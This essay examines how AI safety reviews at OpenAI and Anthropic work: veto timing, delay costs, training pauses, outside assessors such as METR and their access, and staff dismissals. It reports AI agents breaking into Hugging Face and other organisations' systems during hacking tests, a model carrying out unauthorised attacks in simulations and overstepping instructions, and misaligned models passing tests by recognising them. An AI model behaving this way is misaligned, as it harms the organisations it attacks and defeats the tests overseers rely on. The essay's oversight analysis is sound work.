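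The calculation assumes that reviewers object equally often with and without a veto. They may not. An adviser can raise a doubt at little cost, whereas a committee that blocks a launch takes responsibility for the lost revenue and may have to defend itself to angry colleagues. Imagine that advisers object to 10 launches out of 40 and executives accept 6 of the objections. A committee with a veto objects to only 4 and wins every time. The advisers have changed more launches, even though executives overruled them 4 times and nobody ever defied the committee. (The 4 that the committee stopped might have been the most dangerous, in which case it could still have prevented more harm.)

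Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC relies mostly on questions and requests, which are easy to make, and that executives know it could refuse to approve a release if they ignored them. If so, most of the veto's influence will never show up as a refusal.

### Never needed, never dared or bypassed

A review body that never uses its veto may not have needed it, because teams fixed their models beforehand or the models were already safe enough. Its members may also have feared losing their seats or starting another crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. Or the company may have bypassed the body. An outsider sees no refusals in any of these cases, but the body's internal records would differ from case to case.

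| Why there were no refusals | What members thought before deciding | Order of events | What happened to objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never needed | Few serious doubts | Review, then release | Staff fixed the fault |
| Never dared | Serious doubts, then approval | Review, then release | Members dropped them |
| Bypassed | Nothing, because nobody had asked them | Release, then review or none | Members objected too late, if at all |

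Bypassing the reviewers is the easiest problem to detect. An investigator would list each time people outside the company first used a model, including in small tests by partners, and compare those dates with the dates of the reviewers' decisions. The test of GPT-4 in India would stand out immediately. The list has to come from the systems that serve the models, because a launch that nobody sent for review won't appear in the reviewers' minutes.

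It is harder to tell whether a board never used its veto because no release warranted it or because members were afraid to object. Written assessments from each member before the discussion would help if members also recorded why they later changed their minds. The assessments could also expose herding. A member who wrote "not ready" on Monday and voted yes on Thursday may have seen a new test result in between. If the record contains no new evidence and a competitor launched on Wednesday, the change looks more like a loss of nerve. Minutes alone could easily miss this, since members who are afraid to object may also be afraid to have their doubts recorded.

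The SSC has used its power to delay releases, so none of the three explanations fits it completely. It could still have let the most valuable launches proceed and asked for delays only to less valuable ones. To check this, an outsider would need to know how long each of the two formal delays lasted, how much OpenAI expected it to cost and what changed in the model before release.

Kolter cited confidentiality for saying so little in 2025. That is a fair reason for an unreleased model, but a much weaker one for a model that has been on sale for a year. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to include the committee's delays in the annual public mission report it promised the attorneys general. If OpenAI won't publish them, the California Attorney General could ask about them privately. The agreement requires senior company officials to be available to meet with the Attorney General's office every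 quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's directors to be available twice a year.

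## How the timing of review limits what it can change

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch the day before it is due, but by then a halt costs the company far more than it would have three months earlier. Reviewers who object late therefore need stronger evidence to get the same result, even from executives who care about safety.

### What a delay has to be worth

A rational decision-maker delays a release when *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the loss if the harm occurs and *C* is the loss from delaying. This is equivalent to delaying when *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

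Suppose the harm would be a loss of 1,000 units. Some months before release, a delay loses 10 units, so any probability of harm above 1% justifies it. On the eve of release, a delay loses 100 units, so the probability has to be above 10%. A reviewer whose tests suggest a 4% chance of harm should win the argument for delay in the first case and lose it in the second, with the same tests. To get from 4% to 10%, the reviewer would need new evidence about 2.7 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't.

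Money the company has already spent on the model shouldn't affect whether it delays the release, because that money is gone either way. But a delay does more harm to the company once customers have made plans around the release date and other teams have built products on the model, or if a rival may be about to launch.

The simple rule assumes that a delay removes the whole risk, which is less likely close to release. Engineers can retrain a model that deceives its users if they have months, but in the last week they can mostly just add filters or limit access. The rule also assumes that the company bears all of the harm, though much of it would fall on other people. If a delay prevents a share *e* of the harm and the company bears a share *s*, the company gains from a delay only when *p* > *C* ÷ (*s* × *e* × *H*).

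| Assumption | Probability needed months ahead (*C* = 10) | Probability needed on the eve (*C* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay prevents all the harm, and the company bears all of it | 1% | 10% |
| Delay prevents 80% of the harm months ahead but 40% on the eve | 1.25% | 25% |
| Delay prevents all the harm, but the company bears a tenth of it | 10% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a company that considered only its own losses would never gain from a delay just before release, although society would gain from one at anything above 10%. Lawsuits and reputational damage increase the share of losses a company bears, so real companies probably fall between the first and last rows.

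An executive who rejects a late objection may therefore be reasoning correctly about a bad situation, so late rejections are weaker evidence of bad faith than critics tend to assume. Early review is also limited, because the model isn't finished, its safeguards may not exist yet, and a test of a half-trained version can miss what the final one will do. Late evidence does sometimes change the decision, as it did when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch.

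### Compressed testing in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July the *Washington Post* reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush through a new testing process to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set. Before the tests began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. A member of the preparedness team told the paper that the tests had taken a week, which was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been squeezed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

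The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI's published safety document, however, rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium", a level at which its framework allowed release. If that rating was right, the rushed review reached the correct answer. But given the party and the conference, OpenAI would probably have found a different answer very hard to act on by then.

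In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and one person who had tested it said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

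That reply is reasonable for dangers the company already knows how to measure, since software can run thousands of questions overnight. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of, which testers tend to find by using a model for a long time and following up on anything that looks odd.

Former staff complained that OpenAI sometimes ran its safety tests on an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical". Using an earlier version means testing can start sooner and delay the release less, but reviewers then have to trust that later training changed nothing important.

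These accounts describe OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 and come mostly from unnamed newspaper sources. The company's process has changed considerably since then.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected to the launch the evening before.

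Thiokol's engineers had learned that afternoon that the night would be unusually cold. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal, and the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had shown some of the worst leakage. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA had already postponed the flight several times. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation, and his colleague Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

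Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to support the launch without asking the engineers to vote, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

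The cost of waiting doesn't justify the decision to launch. *Endeavour*, the replacement shuttle, cost about $1.7 billion. At an invented but fairly generous cost of $5 million, waiting for warmer weather would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the shuttle by more than about 0.3 percentage points, even without counting the crew's lives.

By that evening, the burden of proof had changed. Boisjoly testified that the engineers, who normally had to show that a launch was safe, had to prove that this one was unsafe. They had only a few hours to assemble their charts, which weren't very persuasive. One launch at 75°F had also shown leakage, and the engineers left out the flights without damage. Nearly all of those flights were in warm weather, so including them would have made the effect of cold much clearer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*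 (1996), puts less weight on pressure that night and more on the years in which NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept seal damage as normal.

Her account is also a reason not to rely on timing alone. In July 1985, six months before the Challenger accident, Boisjoly wrote to his managers that a failed joint could kill people. That left plenty of time to act, but shuttle flights continued.

### Risks that come before release

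Even a well-timed release review covers only part of a model's life. Staff test and use a model long before customers get it, and some of the worst outcomes don't require a release. Someone who steals the weights has the model whatever the company later decides, and an agent with internet access can attack other people's computers from inside a laboratory.

Even a perfect review on launch day would have come too late for two problems at OpenAI. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the test itself caused harm. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had also been training models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it noticed this only after the break-in.

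The risk from internal use adds up before the release review. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for ten weeks before the review, and each week carries a 0.5% chance of a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident by the time reviewers meet is about 5% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). Refusing the release would protect customers, but it would come too late to reduce the risk from those ten weeks.

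Internal use can also affect later models. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones and grade their answers, so a fault in a model that never goes on sale could still spread to its successors. OpenAI has recognised this problem. Guidelines it published in September 2026 recommend that staff be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

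The companies' written rules cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But the risk process in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

Anthropic's policy, as quoted in the post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, allows 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks after the company determines that a model in internal use is covered. Staff can be using the model throughout those 30 days, before outsiders have read anything about the risks. (The post's complaint about Mythos rests on a separate rule, for models that Anthropic has deployed publicly.)

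### OpenAI's pauses in training

Anthropic's 2023 policy already called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods), including during training, and OpenAI's first framework called for them after every doubling. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Those tests mostly measured what a model could do. In 2026 the companies also began to ask whether it was safe to continue training a model.

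In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. During the pause, staff attacked and strengthened their own research systems and extended monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

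OpenAI's monitoring had focused on frontier training runs and internal use of its strongest models, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover some other runs in which models used tools. After the break-in, the company stopped research jobs that let frontier models run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to resume in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first.

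OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Early delays are less disruptive than late ones on average, but stopping a large training run halfway can leave a lot of expensive hardware idle and many people without their main job. In this case, though, no customer was waiting for a finished product, and engineers could still rebuild the environment in which the model was learning, which would have been pointless for that model a week before launch.

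OpenAI paused again in September. IT之家 reported on the 29th that the company had stopped training its newest model amid growing reports of agents getting into sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. Both pauses came after problems had occurred. In early September, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

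OpenAI's guidelines are meant to be more predictable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration the company can't yet meet.

The Chinese financial journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

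1. The training team sets out how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the documents. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
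4. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety case should also trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

On paper, this gives the head of safety more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. It also addresses two of the problems from the *Challenger* call. Whoever writes the dissent report has a recognised role and, presumably, more than an afternoon to do the work. The automatic pause also means that the run stops if nobody responds, so nobody has to win a late-night argument to stop it.

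The weak point is that the research executives who hold the vetoes would be judging work they want to succeed, although OpenAI plans to make the leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The company said it was already applying the guidelines and expected to revise them. It doesn't seem to have said whether anyone has vetoed a run.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

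Anthropic moved the decision even earlier, to before the model existed. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full explanation. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and wanted at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

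The period before training is a sensible time to work on security, because the model's weights don't exist yet and can't be stolen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

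Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but a company that announced a six-week delay just before a major launch probably wouldn't expect that kind of rise.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would invite a whistleblower. Both commenters could be partly right, since a company can honestly choose to pause when pausing is convenient. Amodei attributes the decision only to "we", so it isn't clear whether a review body asked for the delay.

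The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated how much Anthropic's postponement of one training run would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because staff can keep improving their methods during the postponement, so the run should start in January with better methods and make up much of the lost time.

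An early delay slows the company down by less than its length in calendar time, because people and computers have other useful things to do. That also makes it easier for a reviewer to get one. But the figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on exactly the same date.

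After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it internally for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei presents this wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

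Two weeks is less than six, but the wait recurs with every new frontier model and delays the point at which each one can speed up work on the next. Lifland projects that repeating it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

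In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Amodei's offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85 km/h.

A more basic gap in the wait as a safety review is that Anthropic has committed to a length of time but not, in the passage Häggström quotes, to any test the model must pass before the two weeks end. Staff may also use the model for other work from the first day. Two weeks is long enough to find some serious faults, and it would be much better to find them before the model starts helping to build its successor than afterwards. But if reviewers are still unsure on day 14, the commitment as written allows the research to begin.

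## What reviewers are allowed to see and say

Reviewers can object only to problems they know about, and most of what they know comes from the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned on Twitter about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't know how well those processes worked.

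Bret Taylor, the board's chair, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues, and cited the outside law firm's finding that the directors hadn't dismissed Altman over product safety. But that finding is about why the directors acted in 2023, and Toner was complaining about what they knew in 2022. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything showing that the board knew about the launch beforehand.

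Somebody may simply have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to report to the board. OpenAI released it as a free research preview, using a model similar to ones that developers could already buy, and hardly anyone expected it to become so popular. That is still a problem for a review body, because whoever decides what to report to it also decides what it can review.

The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now has a right to the safety information the directors receive. That right would have helped little in 2022, when, according to Toner, the directors themselves hadn't heard about the launch.

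Outside assessors depend on the company even more. It supplies the model, the test results and the staff who can explain them, and it usually has some control over what the assessors publish. Consulting outside experts is also optional under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, under which the company "may solicit and obtain" their advice, including opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judge a proposed deployment.

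In practice, OpenAI has often asked for such advice. In November 2025, it said it had supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. But the word "may" leaves the company free to skip outside testing of any model, including one where the results would be awkward.

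### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative recent outside review is METR's review of the *Risk Report* that Anthropic issued in August 2026. The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, that only its staff could use. In one chapter, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, because they probably can't do much harm covertly, undetected severe misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage in many cases. The chapter also includes Claude's review of this argument, which won't reassure readers who doubt Claude's honesty.

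METR published its opinion on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained more than the public one, but it was still Anthropic's own account of its models.

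The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are consistent because the risk is roughly *m* × *c*, where *m* is the probability that a model is seriously misaligned and *c* is the probability that a seriously misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. With invented figures of 10% for *m* and 1% for *c*, the risk is 0.1%, even though the chance of misalignment is quite high. If the next model is more capable and *c* rises to 20%, the risk becomes 2%, even if the company trains its models just as well as before. An agreement that rests on limited capabilities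 therefore goes out of date quickly.

Good test results don't necessarily reduce *m* by much. Suppose a well-behaved model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 80% of the time because it recognises that it is being tested. A pass then lowers *m* from 10% to only about 8.6%. If the misaligned model passed only 20% of the time, *m* would fall to about 2.3%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

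The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It is useful that METR told outsiders this, but they can't judge whether METR overreacted without seeing the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any of their conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, since the review was quite critical. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because an assessor who hopes to see the next report has a reason to soften criticism before the company reads it.

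### More access, and more redactions

METR soon got better terms. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

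METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

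METR saw fairly little in October and published its review without redactions. In November it saw a great deal but had to leave out most of its best evidence. The November arrangement is probably better for safety, because a few informed people can at least warn everyone else. Anthropic also had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the AI race more dangerous.

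But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. More readers would help most when the evidence is this uncertain. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Unlike an accountant, who can check a company's books against rules that other accountants know, METR has to work out what the evidence means before it can judge the risk, and in this case it can't publish most of that analysis.

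METR disagreed more pointedly in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date Anthropic's report covered.

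### Reviews that arrive after the release

METR's October review appeared more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos 5. Most of METR's other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also came out when customers already had the models.

The earliest review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), about whether two models might sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public version to change to match it.

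In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5 before its release, running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through the same kind of interface that programmers use. Anthropic supplied a small amount of extra information. The tasks were too easy to show Mythos 5's limits, but METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

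| Outside review | Models | When METR published it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, sabotage report, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About five and three months after release | None |
| METR, sabotage report, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Five weeks after release | Anthropic revised its report |
| METR, automated research, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Three months after the release of Opus 4.6 | METR expected a revised report |
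| METR, capability tests, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | On the day Anthropic announced it | None |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment, October 2026 | Mythos 5, Model 2 and others | Four months after the announcement of Mythos 5 | None |

No public account seems to credit any of these reviews with stopping, delaying or restricting a release. Their clearest effect was to change Anthropic's documents. Those changes matter beyond the documents themselves if the company bases later decisions on the corrected argument, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

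A late review can still be useful for the next model, which is the premise of Anthropic's plan to publish Risk Reports every few months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was not connected to any launch, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Such work is poorly suited to changing a launch date, but it covers a risk that a launch review can miss.

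The best evidence that outside review changes what a company knows is an incident Anthropic had missed until it prepared transcripts for METR. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In August, staff assembling the transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the fourth incident they found there, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

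Anthropic's staff found the incident themselves because they had to give METR the evidence. This is close to anticipatory influence, although staff might have noticed the gap eventually anyway. They found the incident about six months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, too late to affect that release.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also published late, on 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra came out. It reported that in simulations the model had carried out a range of unauthorised attacks, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the leader of the institute's alignment testing team, quoted by Jackson, still found the behaviour concerning.

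It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew about these results before the launch. The report appeared the same day OpenAI confirmed it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had overstepped its instructions. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After Anthropic's promise in September, Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations will mostly look at models that are being trained or used internally, so none of their work amounts to approving a particular launch.

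OpenAI says that, depending on the work, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the researchers responsible for them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
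| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

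OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes looking for the same fault in four places: the incentives in training, test results, models' behaviour when staff use them, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. This design is sensible because a model that behaves only when it recognises a test might pass the tests but still show the fault when staff use it.

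Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms reviewers work under. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see selected alignment tests, documents arguing that training is safe, and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

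If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the SSC. It can also go to the SSC directly. Few outside assessors have had this kind of access to people who can halt a release.

The SSC will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. An independent account of the company's tests would let the committee check some of what OpenAI's employees tell it. This term seems more likely than any of the others to affect a deployment decision.

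Transluce can tell the public much less than it can tell the SSC. OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information, and it can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses. That includes every model before its release, so if Transluce found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI planned to launch in February, it could tell the SSC in January but not the customers.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles also include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit before the company fixes them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats these flaws separately from most problems with a model's behaviour, which are less dangerous to publish early. If a model flatters its users, for instance, they would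 be better off knowing immediately.

### What employees may tell an assessor

Documents rarely contain everything that staff know. For example, a reviewer who read only the test scores for the GPT-4o update would have missed the expert testers' unease. Access to employees may therefore matter as much as access to models.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

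OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A company has decent reasons to keep some private conversations closed to outsiders, but Altman promised "employee-like" access, and employees can normally talk to colleagues without approval.

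Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also restrict its use of what OpenAI employees say in conversation. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it couldn't find the gap and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo couldn't repeat what the engineer said, but it could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

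The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are wrong. It works less well when the company's records are incomplete, because the engineer's memory may be the only evidence.

### Ties between assessors and companies

Few people have the skills to assess a frontier model, and those who do tend to know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges says that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

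The first objection is reasonable, but METR's record counts against the idea that friendship determines its conclusions. METR said that one of Anthropic's reports didn't adequately support its claim and that another was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because however honest METR is, Anthropic could invite a more lenient reviewer next year.

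Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is a good sign, but it is still uncomfortable for an independent assessor to evaluate a possible buyer. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to trust them.

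Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, which avoids the simplest conflict of interest, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are sensible, but OpenAI could also use the screening to keep out an assessor it found difficult. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period would help if it stopped assessors from moving straight into jobs at the company they had just assessed.

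### The three dismissals

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

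The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

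The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher could break a real rule about confidential information while trying to help an outside investigator, and a company could enforce that rule more readily against people who had become inconvenient. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more sensitive information or the private affairs of former staff. But without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell whether dismissal was proportionate.

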